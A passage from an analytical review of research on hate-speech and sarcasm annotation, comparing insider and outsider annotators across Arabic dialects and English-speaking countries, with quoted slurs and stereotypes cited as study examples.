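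In May 2021, during an eleven-day war between Israel and Hamas, many Arab users accused Facebook of deleting posts that supported the Palestinians. For *Who Should Set the Standards?*, Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025) collected 448 deleted Arabic posts, 82% of them about the conflict. They recruited 106 Arabic speakers from Arab countries through the crowdsourcing site Appen and had ten of them judge each post. The annotators did not know that the posts came from Facebook or that Facebook had removed them. They first checked each post against an Arabic translation of Facebook's standards, then gave their own opinion on whether it should be removed.

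Annotators found no violation in 59% of the 4,480 judgments and opposed removal in 71%. On 53% of the posts, at least seven of the ten annotators saw no violation, and on 33% at least seven agreed with Facebook that there was one. Annotators were more evenly split on the rest.

The annotators mostly agreed with Facebook about posts that attacked a group, including Jews and Israelis, but mostly disagreed with it about posts that supported the Palestinians or armed groups such as Hamas. One deleted post was a prayer for God's mercy on Sheikh Ahmed Yassin, the founder of Hamas, and none of its ten annotators wanted it removed. Magdy and colleagues suggest that the annotators saw the prayer as common decency, while Facebook may have seen it as support for a terrorist.

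Both sides could have understood the prayer, and the study does not show that anyone at Facebook misread the post. The translated standards prohibited support or praise for people engaged in terrorist activity but did not name any such people, so the annotators had to decide whether Yassin was one and whether praying for the dead counts as praise. Their labels may reflect different norms or just incomplete guidelines.

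Magdy and colleagues could not tell whether a moderator or software made each of Facebook's decisions, or whether the moderator knew Arabic. Some removals may have followed from blanket rules, such as the one on the word "shaheed" ("martyr") that Meta later relaxed.

How the researchers obtained the posts is a more serious limitation. One of them published a survey form on a personal Facebook account with about 10,000 followers, mostly Arabs, and asked people to submit posts that Facebook had deleted. Users shared the form more than 1,300 times. Of those who submitted posts, 93% called Facebook "highly biased", 44% were in Egypt and only 4% were in Palestine. People who felt wronged had more reason to take part than people who had posted plain abuse. The 59% is therefore not an estimate of Facebook's error rate in Arabic, which may well be lower.

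The annotators were recruited separately through Appen, so this recruitment affected which posts they saw, not who judged them. Magdy and colleagues also acknowledge that, without a non-Arab comparison group, they cannot tell whether the annotators disagreed with Facebook because of Arab norms or because users in general read the standards differently.

Meta also commissioned BSR, the non-profit that had assessed Meta's effects in Myanmar, to review the company's conduct during the same war. The 2022 review contained 21 recommendations. Magdy and colleagues report that Meta committed to carrying out ten of them in full and four in part, and to assessing whether the rest were feasible.

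### One day of Twitter in eight languages

A random sample avoids the problem of people choosing which posts to submit. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues started with every public tweet from a 24-hour period in September 2022. They drew 45,000 tweets for each of eight languages and for each of four countries where English dominates on Twitter (the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya), or 540,000 in all. They selected a third of these in proportion to early likes, replies and shares.

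Each of the twelve groups had three annotators, who were native or near-native speakers familiar with the local setting. All three labelled every tweet in their group as hateful, offensive or neutral under Twitter's own hate speech policy, and the majority label was kept. The first author then checked every tweet that at least one annotator had called hateful. This helped apply the policy more consistently across groups, but one person is unlikely to be an insider to all twelve. The check also could not recover hateful tweets that all three annotators had missed.

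Five months later, the researchers checked which tweets were still online. The table covers the 30,000 randomly chosen tweets in each language, except for kappa, which covers all 45,000.

| Language | Hateful tweets found | Removed after five months | Agreement between annotators (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 58 | 26% | 0.42 |
| Indonesian | 37 | 24% | 0.43 |
| Turkish | 151 | 23% | 0.65 |
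| Arabic | 76 | 22% | 0.43 |
| French | 181 | 20% | 0.51 |
| Spanish | 97 | 18% | 0.36 |
| German | 74 | 16% | 0.62 |
| Portuguese | 32 | 9% | 0.38 |

Overall, 20% of the hateful tweets were gone, and their authors had probably deleted some of those. Twitter had suspended the accounts behind only 8.6% of the hateful tweets. Hateful tweets were barely more likely to disappear than neutral ones, while about half of the tweets with scams or adult content disappeared.

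Twitter's removal rates for hateful tweets did not differ significantly between languages, although the study had so few hateful tweets in each language that it could have missed a moderate gap. In the country samples, removal rates ranged from 8% in Nigeria to 19% in India, and those differences were only marginally significant. If hate speech stayed up mainly because outsiders misread it, Twitter, an American company, should have done much better in English than in Arabic or Indonesian. Three-quarters of the hateful English tweets stayed online, which suggests that Twitter's main problem was failing to act on hate speech in any language.

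A staffing simulation by Tonneau and colleagues supports the same conclusion. In the simulated system, software ranks tweets and moderators review the worst first. With the number of moderators Twitter reported in 2023, the system would have meaningfully reduced exposure to hate speech in English, French and German, but almost not at all in Arabic, Spanish or Portuguese. In practice, however, Twitter removed a larger share of hateful tweets in Arabic than in German.

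Agreement (kappa) was 0.42 for English tweets from anywhere in the world, but between 0.51 and 0.64 in each of the four country samples. Annotators may agree more when the tweets come from a single country they know, but this comparison is only suggestive because the groups had different annotators and different mixes of content.

### Are insiders partisan?

People who know a conflict well are often on one side of it, and in a war they have even stronger reasons to favour a particular reading than the local experts in Chicago did.

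The Arabic study offers some evidence against this worry. Its annotators found a violation in 41% of judgments but wanted removal in only 29%, so they often applied rules they personally disagreed with. They also flagged hatred of Jews and Israelis, even though 88% of respondents in a 2021 survey of 14 Arab countries did not recognise Israel. But the researchers had mixed in 50 test posts with obvious answers, some racist or inciting violence, and had excluded annotators who got more than a fifth of these wrong. This would have removed some of the people least willing to flag hate speech. Partisanship is also more likely to affect judgments of posts about Hamas than of open abuse, and nobody with other sympathies labelled the posts about Hamas.

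The researchers may have sympathies too. Two of the Arabic study's three researchers state that they sympathise with the Palestinians, and the third is described as neutral. In *Social Media Platforms Are Spreading Violent Warmongering Content Encouraging All-Out War*, DAIR staff call the Tigray war a genocide of Tigrayans and press platforms to remove more content. This does not make their reading of "Clean the cockroaches" wrong, because anyone can check how government supporters used the word. But a panel that included supporters of the federal government might have labelled less clear-cut posts differently.

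The agreement figures for the Amharic dataset don't suggest that Amharic speakers were unusually divided, though disagreement between insiders is sometimes taken as a sign of partisanship. The dataset's 11 annotators came from varied ethnic and religious backgrounds, and all five who labelled a tweet agreed only 39% of the time. But if each annotator independently gave the usual answer 83% of the time, all five would still give it on only 0.83⁵, or 39%, of tweets. The dataset's kappa of 0.49 is also close to the 0.50 that Tonneau and colleagues found for ordinary tweets and the 0.52 in the Arabic study, although the samples and categories differ.

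The five annotators had more trouble deciding whom a tweet attacked. All five agreed on the target in only 14% of the tweets that the majority considered ethnic hatred. *Exploring Boundaries and Intensities in Offensive and Hate Speech* gives the example of a tweet about "the terrorist Oromo-led government". All five called it hateful, but they disagreed on whether its target was ethnic, political or both. Most Ethiopian parties have an ethnic base, so the two categories overlap, and even annotators with no political loyalties could disagree about this tweet. To detect partisanship, a study would need to compare how annotators from different ethnic groups label the same posts.

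A single decision is even harder to interpret. The Oversight Board describes a post from the Ethiopian war that urged the national army to "turn its gun" on the prime minister's group and told government forces to surrender or die. Two Amharic-speaking reviewers left it up. They might have sympathised with the rebels or thought that the rules allowed one army to threaten another. Meta sent the post for further review through a temporary centre that brought in experts on the conflict.

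Annotators sometimes say that they cannot be neutral. Cheboi, Hawke and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Conflict Analysis*, worked with six peacebuilders in Kenya and five in Sudan to label posts for software that detects polarising language and hate speech. The Sudanese group, which included political activists and human rights researchers, labelled posts about the ongoing war in their own country, sometimes just after an atrocity. In later interviews, participants said that trauma and ideology inevitably shaped their judgment, and that people so close to the material could not achieve "non-bias". This is credible, but the interviews do not show how many labels were affected or in which direction.

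### The case for outside reviewers

An outsider usually has no relatives in the war and is harder for a local government or armed group to pressure. Applying the same policies everywhere also helps platforms resist government interference, according to the Social Science Research Council's summary of CDT's research on Kiswahili. TikTok instead adapts some of its policies to each region, which can make it harder for users to challenge local norms that violate their rights. If most people in a country despise a minority, they may be the wrong group to decide what counts as hate speech against it.

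These are mainly arguments about who writes the rules. A platform can have one global policy and still ask local people to apply it, as Tonneau and colleagues did. JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform, assigns moderators to content in their native language, and its users seem satisfied, but it is unclear whether this would work on a much larger scale. Outsiders are not automatically neutral either, since someone who knows a war only from foreign news coverage may have picked up one side's account without noticing.

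Discussion partly addresses the problem of partisanship because annotators have to give reasons for their labels. Votes alone don't show which labels are informed and which are partisan. If an annotator says in a meeting that government supporters use "Woyane" for all Tigrayans, the others can check that claim. An annotator who simply dislikes a party will find it harder to give a reason that persuades people who don't. This only works if the group includes people from more than one side and they can speak freely. Five activists with similar politics may discuss a post at length without ever questioning an assumption they share.

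Discussion is also slow. Tonneau and colleagues assume that a careful moderator can review 100 tweets an hour, or 340 posts in about three and a half hours. The experts on Tigray spread the same number over four months. A platform would have time to discuss only a small share of its content, most likely the posts on which moderators disagree. The peacebuilders in Kenya and Sudan used a similar rule, discussing posts with high disagreement and posts that annotators had marked for review, but this would still miss any coded insult that all the annotators had misread.

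## Experiments with a known answer: sarcasm and unfamiliar dialects

In the relabelling studies, researchers had no way to check a label against what the writer meant, but with sarcasm they can ask the writer. If a woman posts that she loves being ignored and says she was being sarcastic, an annotator who labels the post sincere has misread her intention. By contrast, two people who disagree about whether a joke is offensive may both have good reasons for their view. An annotator who misses sarcasm has not necessarily been careless, because the writer may have left too few clues.

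Most sarcasm datasets were not labeled by the people who wrote the texts. Their makers search for hashtags such as #sarcasm or ask other people to judge each text, so an apparent mistake may be an error in the dataset's labels. *BARRAC* (2026), which adapts an English sentiment analysis method to Arabic dialects, lists "questionable annotation" among the causes of its errors on Arabic sarcasm datasets. One example is a text complaining that forecasters had promised snow and the day turned out hot.

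### Twenty-two annotators and 1,400 Arabic sentences

Arabic speakers share a formal standard, Modern Standard Arabic, which they learn at school and read in the news, but they grow up speaking regional dialects. Moroccan and Egyptian Arabic are about as mutually intelligible as Spanish and Romanian, according to *Towards Responsible Natural Language Annotation for the Varieties of Arabic* (Bergman and Diab, 2022). A native Arabic speaker can therefore be asked to annotate a post in a dialect they don't know well.

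In *The Effect of Arabic Dialect Familiarity on Data Annotation*, Abu Farha and Magdy (2022) tested whether annotators' familiarity with a dialect affects their labels. They asked 22 native Arabic speakers to judge whether sentences were sarcastic and which dialect they were in, and collected five annotations for each of 1,400 sentences. Eleven of the annotators had grown up speaking Egyptian Arabic, six Levantine, four Maghrebi (the dialects of north-west Africa) and only one Gulf Arabic, so every result for "Gulf annotators" describes one person.

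Only 200 of the sentences were sarcastic, so an annotator who never chose that label would be right 86% of the time. Abu Farha and Magdy used the F1 score instead of accuracy. F1 combines precision (P), the share of sentences labelled sarcastic that were sarcastic, and recall (R), the share of sarcastic sentences that the annotator found. The formula is 2PR / (P + R). An annotator who finds 120 of the 200 sarcastic sentences and wrongly flags 120 others has a recall of 0.6, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of about 0.55. Calling every sentence sarcastic would give an F1 of 0.25.

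Levantine speakers scored 0.58 overall, the Gulf speaker 0.53, Egyptian speakers 0.50 and Maghrebi speakers 0.48. The table breaks these scores down by the dialect of the text, with annotators' scores on their own dialect in bold.

| Dialect of text | Sarcastic sentences | Egyptian annotators | Levantine annotators | Gulf annotator | Maghrebi annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian | 131 of 520 | **0.60** | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
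| Levantine | 22 of 168 | 0.43 | **0.41** | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Gulf | 10 of 176 | 0.27 | 0.42 | **0.40** | 0.22 |
| Maghrebi | 21 of 54 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.60 | **0.74** |
| Standard Arabic | 16 of 482 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.31 |

Abu Farha and Magdy conclude that annotators generally did best on Egyptian texts or on their own dialect, and they recommend recruiting native speakers of each dialect. But F1 depends on how common sarcasm is. Labelling every sentence sarcastic would score 0.56 on the Maghrebi sentences but only 0.11 on the Gulf ones. Comparing annotators on the same texts, along each row, is therefore safer.

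On that reading, native speakers had only a small, inconsistent advantage. In every dialect, at least one other group scored as high or higher. Levantine speakers outscored Egyptians on Egyptian sarcasm, and Egyptians outscored Levantine speakers on Levantine sarcasm. The Maghrebi annotators showed the clearest sign of an advantage, with the lowest scores on the other three dialects but a tie for the highest on their own. The Egyptian and Maghrebi annotators also did much worse on Gulf texts than the Gulf speaker did. Both results rest on very few sarcastic sentences (21 Maghrebi and 10 Gulf).

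With so few people, other differences between the groups could also affect the scores. The seven women outscored the 15 men on all four dialects, by as much as 0.13 on Maghrebi texts. If one dialect group included more of the women, or more careful readers, its scores would be higher for reasons unrelated to dialect.

### Where the answer key came from

Only the 200 sarcastic items in the test set were labelled by the people who wrote them, according to *SemEval-2022 Task 6* by Abu Farha, Oprea and colleagues (2022), who built the set. Abu Farha and Magdy, however, describe all the labels this way. The builders paid Arabic speakers to write the sarcastic sentences on the spot. The other 1,200 items are tweets that all the annotators of an older dataset had labelled non-sarcastic.

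An annotator who misses one of the 200 has therefore misread the writer's intention, but one who flags a tweet as sarcastic only disagrees with earlier annotators. Recall thus measures errors about intention, while precision also depends on the earlier annotators' labels. Many of the roughly 2,000 sentences the writers supplied did not seem truly sarcastic to the researchers, so they hired native speakers of each dialect to check them.

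### Knowing a dialect and recognising it

Annotators also listed the dialects they knew. In seven cases, annotators from the same group differed on whether they knew another dialect or standard Arabic. Those who claimed to know it scored higher in two cases, lower in four and the same in one. Maghrebi speakers who said they knew Gulf Arabic scored 0.46 on it, against 0.17 for those who did not. But on Levantine texts, Maghrebi speakers who claimed to know the dialect scored 0.29, against 0.41 for those who did not. Abu Farha and Magdy suggest that some annotators guessed or underestimated what they knew.

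Recognising the dialect of a particular sentence was a better predictor. In 15 of the 20 combinations of annotator group and text variety, the sarcasm score was higher when annotators had identified the dialect correctly. This does not prove that recognition helped them, because familiar local words may make a sentence's dialect easier to recognise and its meaning easier to understand.

Annotators were often wrong about the dialect without knowing it. Egyptian speakers correctly identified 88% of Egyptian sentences, but they also labelled more than half of the sentences in every other dialect and in standard Arabic as Egyptian. Levantine speakers recognised only 29% of Levantine sentences and mistook 40% for Gulf Arabic. A project that relies on annotators to skip unfamiliar dialects would miss many such cases, because annotators would not skip sentences they mistook for their own dialect.

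### How much of the error comes from dialect

People often miss sarcasm in their own language. In *Sarcasm Detection is Way Too Easy!*, Abu Farha, Wilson and colleagues (2022) tested native speakers on the same Arabic sentences and on an English set of the same size. Individual annotators averaged an F1 of 0.525 in Arabic and 0.523 in English. The English annotators did no better, even though they didn't face dialect differences as large as those between Moroccan and Syrian Arabic. The comparison is rough because the two sets may not be equally hard, but it suggests that dialect explains a small part of the errors in Arabic.

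Missing context explains more of the errors. The English annotators' majority vote missed 39 of the 200 sarcastic texts. Of those, 14 required knowing something about the speaker, and another 13 required knowledge of the world. Context also helps explain why people did far better when they saw a sarcastic sentence beside the same writer's non-sarcastic version. Individual annotators then identified the sarcastic one 91% of the time in Arabic and 82% in English, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

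Majority voting improved the labels, raising F1 to 0.665 in Arabic and 0.613 in English. Voting helps less when most annotators lack the same knowledge, as the Chicago students did. The majority missed eight of the 21 sarcastic Arabic sentences with dialect-specific words (38%), compared with 23% of the other sarcastic Arabic sentences, though with only 21 sentences the difference could be chance. One of the eight was a plea to stay a little longer that used words from parts of Palestine.

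The best software from a 2022 competition, built on a language model trained on a billion tweets, missed only one of the 21. It also produced more than twice as many false alarms as the human majority, so this doesn't show that it detects sarcasm better overall. But it may have been trained on local words that most of the annotators didn't know.

Factors other than dialect also affect how well annotators understand sarcasm in English. Abu Farha and Magdy cite an earlier experiment by Oprea and Magdy (2020), who collected sarcastic tweets from the people who had posted them and asked annotators from different backgrounds to label them. An annotator's country, age and status as a native English speaker all had a statistically significant effect on their understanding. The effect of age means that even people from the same country with the same first language can have trouble understanding each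 other's sarcasm.

### Indian annotators and American text

*How Do Cultural Differences Impact the Quality of Sarcasm Annotation?* (Joshi, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2016) examined cultural differences between people who were all fluent in English. Two Indian linguists, each with more than 8,000 hours of experience annotating English, labelled 2,278 tweets and 5,854 forum posts from the United States. The study compared their labels with earlier ones from American annotators, not with labels from the writers themselves, so a disagreement shows that the Indian and American readings differed but not which was right.

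On the tweets, the two Indian annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.69, and with the Americans at 0.52 and 0.51. The Americans had agreed with each other at 0.81. This pattern would be expected if each pair shared knowledge that the other lacked. On the forum posts, one Indian annotator agreed with the Americans at 0.57 and the other at only 0.29. Both were women over 50 in the same profession, so differences between individuals can be as large as the supposed cultural difference.

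Some disagreements clearly involved missing knowledge. The linguists took "Love going to work and being sent home after two hours" as sincere because they did not consider that the writer might have had a long commute or lost the job. They had to look up Terri Schiavo, the subject of an American political dispute. They were unsure whether "Suns out and I'm working,#yay" described a pleasant day, given the heat in India. Another difficult tweet was about West Ham, a London football club, so the Americans may also have been outsiders to some of this "American" text.

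Other disagreements may have come from the task. The linguists reported becoming suspicious of every sentence because they knew they were looking for sarcasm. In roughly four-fifths of their disagreements with the Americans over the tweets, the linguists saw sarcasm and the Americans did not. Missing context about the writer could cause that, but so could being told to look for sarcasm in sentence after sentence.

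Joshi and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on the Indian labels and on the American labels, and tested both against the American ones. They measured AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random sarcastic text above a random non-sarcastic one (0.5 is guessing). Training on the Indian labels lowered AUC from 0.82 to 0.77 on tweets and from 0.73 to 0.67 on forum posts. Neither drop was statistically significant, and Joshi and colleagues conclude that the annotators' difficulties did no significant damage. The result is weak evidence for this, because both scores fell and the test may have been too small to confirm a real loss. The classifiers also used only individual words, so they could hardly have learned the cultural references that the annotators missed.

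Joshi and colleagues also tried to predict whether the Indian and American labels for a text would differ, using its words, its grammar, and the people and places named in it. If this worked, projects could use local annotators only for the texts that need them. The predictions were only slightly better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.56 on tweets and 0.59 on forum posts, though Joshi and colleagues call them effective. On tweets, the predictions were 67% accurate, whereas always predicting agreement would have been about 80% accurate.

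### Measuring how dialectal a sentence is

For Arabic, a more promising signal is how far a sentence departs from the standard language. Keleg, Magdy and Goldwater (2024), in *Estimating the Level of Dialectness Predicts Interannotator Agreement in Multi-dialect Arabic Datasets*, tested this on existing labels. They used a model that scores each sentence's dialectness from 0 (standard Arabic) to 1 (strongly dialectal) but does not identify the dialect. They expected almost any Arabic speaker to understand a low-scoring sentence, and people from other regions to struggle with a high-scoring one.

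They found nine collections of Arabic text whose makers had assigned sentences to annotators without matching dialects. Some collections had labels for several tasks, such as sarcasm and sentiment, giving 15 datasets in all. For each one, they

1. scored every sentence and sorted the sentences into ten bins, from 0–0.1 up to 0.9–1;
2. calculated the percentage of sentences in each bin on which all the annotators agreed;
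3. measured how that percentage changed as the dialectness score rose.

Three of the datasets were for identifying dialects, and the other 12 covered tasks such as sarcasm, sentiment and offensive language. In eight of those 12, full agreement clearly fell as sentences became more dialectal, often by a large margin. Those eight come from five collections, so they should not be counted as eight independent results. Agreement did not clearly fall in two of the three datasets on offensive language, and it rose in one of the 12.

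The result fits the idea that outsiders misread dialect, but Keleg and colleagues did not know which dialects the annotators spoke. Perhaps native speakers also disagree more about dialectal sentences, which tend to be informal and personal.

The measure could also produce some of the decline, because raw agreement is higher when a label is rare, as it was with the Chicago tweets. Three annotators labelling at random will all agree 86% of the time if each calls 5% of sentences sarcastic (0.95³ + 0.05³), but only 44% of the time if each calls 25% sarcastic. So if dialectal sentences are more often sarcastic or emotional than standard ones, agreement could fall even if annotators understood both equally well. Keleg and colleagues could not use a chance-corrected statistic for every dataset because some did not include individual labels.

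### One recognisable word

High agreement does not show that annotators understood a sentence either. One YouTube comment, with a dialectness score of 0.98, contained the standard Arabic insult "you insect". All three annotators labelled it hate speech, and Keleg and colleagues point out that they could guess the label from the insult alone, even if they could not follow the rest. This may be why agreement did not fall in some of the datasets on offensive language. It could also explain why agreement fell most consistently for labels such as "not sarcastic" and "not offensive", since an annotator usually has to understand the whole sentence to rule out sarcasm or an insult.

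The shortcut often gives the right answer, because people who call someone an insect usually mean to insult them. It fails when the recognisable word is part of a joke or quotation, or means something else in the writer's dialect. Bergman and Diab give several examples of such dialect differences. "Zamel" is a common slur in Morocco, but in Yemen it is a type of singing that became popular during the war, so three Moroccan annotators could unanimously label a Yemeni post about music as hateful. A Levantine phrase that wishes someone good health means "go to hell" in Morocco.

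### Leniency towards one's own dialect

Bergman and Diab, who both worked at Meta, studied this kind of mismatch on Facebook. They sampled about 3,000 posts from each of ten Arab countries and compared the labels of annotators living in Morocco with those of experts from each country. Both groups decided whether to delete a post as hateful or leave it up. The study treated the experts' application of the guidelines as the correct answer, rather than the writer's intention.

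The Moroccan annotators matched the experts most often on Moroccan posts, at 87%. They were also more lenient towards Moroccan posts than towards those from any other country except Saudi Arabia. Bergman and Diab measured leniency with signal detection theory, which treats harmless and hateful posts as two overlapping groups and estimates how hateful a post must seem before an annotator deletes it. A lenient annotator has a high threshold but can still be good at telling the two groups apart.

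Bergman and Diab offer two explanations. Annotators may recognise the sarcasm and idioms that make a post from their own country harmless, in which case some of their harsher labels on posts from other countries are comprehension errors. Or they may give their compatriots the benefit of the doubt, which would be closer to a difference in norms or to favouritism. The high accuracy on Moroccan posts does not show which explanation is right, because the experts on those posts were also Moroccan, and the two groups' labels would match if both were lenient towards their compatriots.

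The 87% may also partly reflect more consistent reference labels. The Moroccan experts agreed with each other on 92% of the posts that more than one of them labelled, while the Egyptian experts agreed on only 64%. With that much disagreement among the Egyptian experts, outsiders could not reliably match their labels.

### Routing only the strongly dialectal items

Bergman and Diab recommend sending each post to annotators who know its variety of Arabic, or at least matching posts to annotators by six broad dialect groups. Political posts may need a finer division, since Moroccans and Tunisians often cannot understand Algerian Arabic. When a project cannot afford this, they advise covering fewer varieties rather than accepting poor labels. Keleg and colleagues support the aim, citing BSR's review of Meta's Arabic enforcement as evidence that sending posts to moderators who don't know the dialect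 leads to unjust moderation. But they warn that software often misidentifies dialects and that crowdsourcing sites may have few speakers of some of them.

Their dialectness score suggests a cheaper procedure. Sentences close to standard Arabic can go to any Arabic speaker. In one sarcasm dataset of 10,547 tweets, about 57% score below 0.1, which would leave roughly 4,500 tweets to consider for routing. Native speakers would then label the highest-scoring of these first, because annotators disagree most on them. Their dialects are also the easiest to identify. In the three dialect identification datasets, annotators agreed more on strongly dialectal sentences, presumably because they contain more local words, and Keleg and colleagues expect such sentences to be easier for software too.

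Sentences in the middle of the scale remain a problem because they contain some dialect, but often too little to show which one. The score also measures language, not cultural knowledge. In one of the sarcastic test sentences, written in the formal style of a news item, the Jordanian citizen loses 79% of his good deeds while driving on the kingdom's streets. This procedure would send it to any Arabic speaker, although a Jordanian is more likely to know what the roads are like. Not every Arabic speaker can read the standard language easily, either, because people learn it through formal education. Six of Abu Farha and Magdy's 22 annotators did not list it among the varieties they knew.

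Keleg and colleagues did not test whether routing sentences to annotators by dialectness improves labels. A direct test would compare native and non-native annotators at each level of dialectness, using sentences whose writers had stated their intended meaning. Abu Farha and Magdy's data could support a first attempt, since they recorded every annotator's native dialect, but 200 sarcastic sentences spread over five varieties and ten bins would average only four per group.

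## Experiments without a known answer: slurs, insults and jokes rated in several countries

Researchers cannot use an author's label to settle whether an insult is hateful or a joke goes too far. Instead, they have shown the same items to people in several countries and compared their labels, which the relabelling studies did not do. When labels differ between two countries, the cause may still be a comprehension error, a difference in norms or chance.

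### Five English-speaking countries

Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, built a dataset called CREHate from 1,580 English posts. They took 980 from an older, mostly American collection. The other 600 are comments from Reddit and YouTube news channels, 150 each from Britain, Australia, Singapore and South Africa. The researchers found these comments by searching for groups and insults that local people had listed. They recruited about 1,060 annotators from those four countries and the United States. For each post, five people from each country decided whether it was hateful, and the majority's answer became that country's label.

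All five countries agreed on only 56.2% of the posts, and four of the five agreed on another 25.5%. Pairs of countries agreed on 78.8% of posts on average. Australia and Britain agreed most often (83.7%), while Singapore and South Africa agreed on 74%.

Much of this is ordinary disagreement between people. Lee and colleagues also drew two random groups of five from the 25 labels on each post, ignoring country, and repeated this 100,000 times. On average, these mixed groups disagreed on 19% of posts, compared with 21% for two countries. The effect of country is too large to be chance, but it averages only about two percentage points, rising to seven for Singapore and South Africa. The baseline is imperfect because each mixed group contains people from several countries. Two panels from the same country would be a better comparison, but five labels per country are too few to form them.

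Lee and colleagues also found that countries agreed less the further apart they were on an index of cultural distance (a correlation of −0.66). The correlation is based on ten pairs of countries. The four pairs that include Singapore have distances between 2.2 and 3.8, and the other six are all below 0.5, so the correlation mostly shows that Singapore differed from the rest. Of the other four countries, South Africa is culturally closest to Singapore but agreed with it least.

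### Sorting the reasons for disagreement

The countries' labels differed on 692 posts. Two of the researchers coded the likely reasons for 400 of these disagreements, using categories from an earlier study. They attributed 44.3% to ambiguity, which includes sarcasm and word play, and 37.5% to subjectivity, which includes personal bias and swearing. Most of the rest involved missing information. Sarcasm was the most common specific reason, followed by personal bias. The codes describe the posts better than the annotators' thinking, because the researchers did not ask annotators why they had chosen a label and inferred "personal bias" mainly from whether a post was about a divisive topic.

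Missing cultural knowledge is the clearest source of comprehension errors. One Singaporean comment mentions the repeal of "377A", which makes little sense to a reader who does not know that this was Singapore's law against sex between men. Another likely example is a joke that asks why "they" planted trees in Harlem and answers, "For free public transit." The joke compares Black people to monkeys, and readers need to know that Harlem is a historically Black neighbourhood to understand it. South Africa was the only country whose majority did not label it hateful. Since 77% of the South African annotators were Black, they probably missed the reference rather than tolerated the insult.

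Annotators from different countries can disagree about swearing because their norms differ or because some of them don't know a word. The post "A pikey calling someone uneducated" uses a British slur for Travellers, and Australia was the only country where most annotators labelled the post as not hateful. Some of the Australians may have been more tolerant of the word, and others may never have heard it.

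Annotators disagree about divisive topics mostly because their norms differ. In one comment, the writer accuses an Irish person of supporting the IRA members who murdered two Australians. Most readers would understand the accusation but could disagree about whether it attacks a nationality or a political position.

Disagreements over sarcasm and word play could come from misunderstanding or from different judgments about what is offensive. Lee and colleagues coded "Gays have cards? are they sparkly?" as sarcasm. One annotator might miss the mockery, while another might notice it and consider it harmless. The same is true of a pun in which jokes about 9/11 victims "always fall flat". Comprehension errors could account for anywhere from less than a fifth to about three-fifths of the coded reasons, depending on how sarcasm and the other kinds of ambiguity are classified.

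The guidelines also encouraged differences in norms by telling annotators to label posts from their own cultural perspective and to consider how people of their nationality would see the posts. A label may therefore be an annotator's guess about what compatriots think rather than a personal view.

### What "I don't know" measures

Annotators could answer "I don't know" instead of giving a label. This answer is the dataset's only direct sign of whether annotators understood a post, but the instructions discouraged it and warned that the researchers might reject people who used it repeatedly. The table shows how often annotators chose it for posts from each country.

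| Origin of posts | "I don't know": annotators from that country | "I don't know": annotators from each other country | Average agreement between countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 4.8% | 2.7% to 8.4% | 72.9% |
| Britain | 5.0% | 0.9% to 6.8% | 74.9% |
| Singapore | 3.4% | 3.6% to 10.4% | 78.3% |
| South Africa | 4.3% | 3.4% to 14.0% | 78.5% |

Australians were the least sure about the South African posts, choosing "I don't know" 14% of the time, compared with 4.3% for South Africans. Yet countries agreed more on these posts than on the Australian ones, even though outsiders seldom said they couldn't judge the Australian posts. Perhaps annotators who didn't understand a South African post chose "I don't know", leaving the decision to people who did. Outsiders may also have misread Australian posts without realising it, or the Australian posts may have covered subjects where norms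 differ more.

*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024), a much larger study, gives another reason to distrust this answer. In it, 4,309 people in 21 countries rated how offensive they found English comments. Participants in North America, Oceania and Western Europe said they did not understand a comment about 6% of the time, compared with 2% in Sub-Saharan Africa. All participants had reported a high level of English, but it is hard to believe that North Americans failed to understand comments three times as often as people in Sub-Saharan Africa. The participants in Sub-Saharan Africa may have been less willing to admit confusion, or less likely to notice it, like the Egyptian annotators who mistook other dialects for their own.

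### Asking people who know both countries

Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024), in *Multi3Hate*, asked people with ties to two countries why annotators in those countries disagreed. They collected 300 memes from an English-language website and translated the captions into German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin. At least five native speakers in each of the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China labelled every meme in their own language. A total of 445 people took part.

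On average, labels from two countries matched on 74% of the memes, compared with 79% for mixed groups. US labels matched German labels on 78% of the memes but Indian labels on only 67%. On memes about transgender people, US and Chinese labels matched 42% of the time, below the 50% expected from coin flips, although these memes used only three of the dataset's 45 images.

Seven people who spoke Hindi and English, and who had been born in India or the United States and lived in the other, then explained the cases where those two countries disagreed. Bui and colleagues sorted the explanations into themes:

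| Explanation of the US–India difference | Share | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Social norms, or sensitivity about minority groups | 53.6% | Norm difference |
| Historical or political context, or a stereotype missing in one country | 31% | Often a comprehension error |
| Ambiguity in the annotation | 10.3% | Unclear |
| Language error | 5.2% | Translation or comprehension error |

Bui and colleagues count the first two rows together as cultural differences, but much of the second row probably belongs with comprehension errors, because an annotator who has never encountered a stereotype can hardly recognise a joke about it. Only the German annotators considered a meme that reads "just in time for new year in cologne" hateful. It alludes to New Year's Eve 2015, when hundreds of people in Cologne reported sexual offences and a dispute over refugees followed. Someone who does not know this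 might take the meme for a remark about a party.

This estimate, the best available, suggests that norm differences are more common than missing knowledge, but that missing knowledge matters too. But the seven people were explaining labels that others had given, so they may have guessed wrong. The researchers had also removed memes with word play because it is hard to translate, and annotators elsewhere may often miss word play.

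### Members of a group who live elsewhere

What insiders know can depend on where they live. *SeeGULL* (Jha, Davani and colleagues, 2023) used language models to generate possible stereotypes, each pairing a nationality with a trait. Three annotators from the region concerned judged each pair. For regions outside North America, three people who lived in North America but identified with a group from the region also judged each pair. For 7,750 of the pairs, at least one annotator in the region recognised the pair as a stereotype.

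The researchers asked whether the stereotype was common in society, and told annotators not to say whether they agreed with it. This makes the task closer to a test of knowledge than a rating of hatefulness is. The two groups still gave different answers:

| Stereotype | Annotators in the region who recognised it | Annotators in North America who recognised it |
|---|---|---|
| Italians are gangsters | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
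| Indians smell bad | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Colombians are poor | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Japanese people are greedy | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

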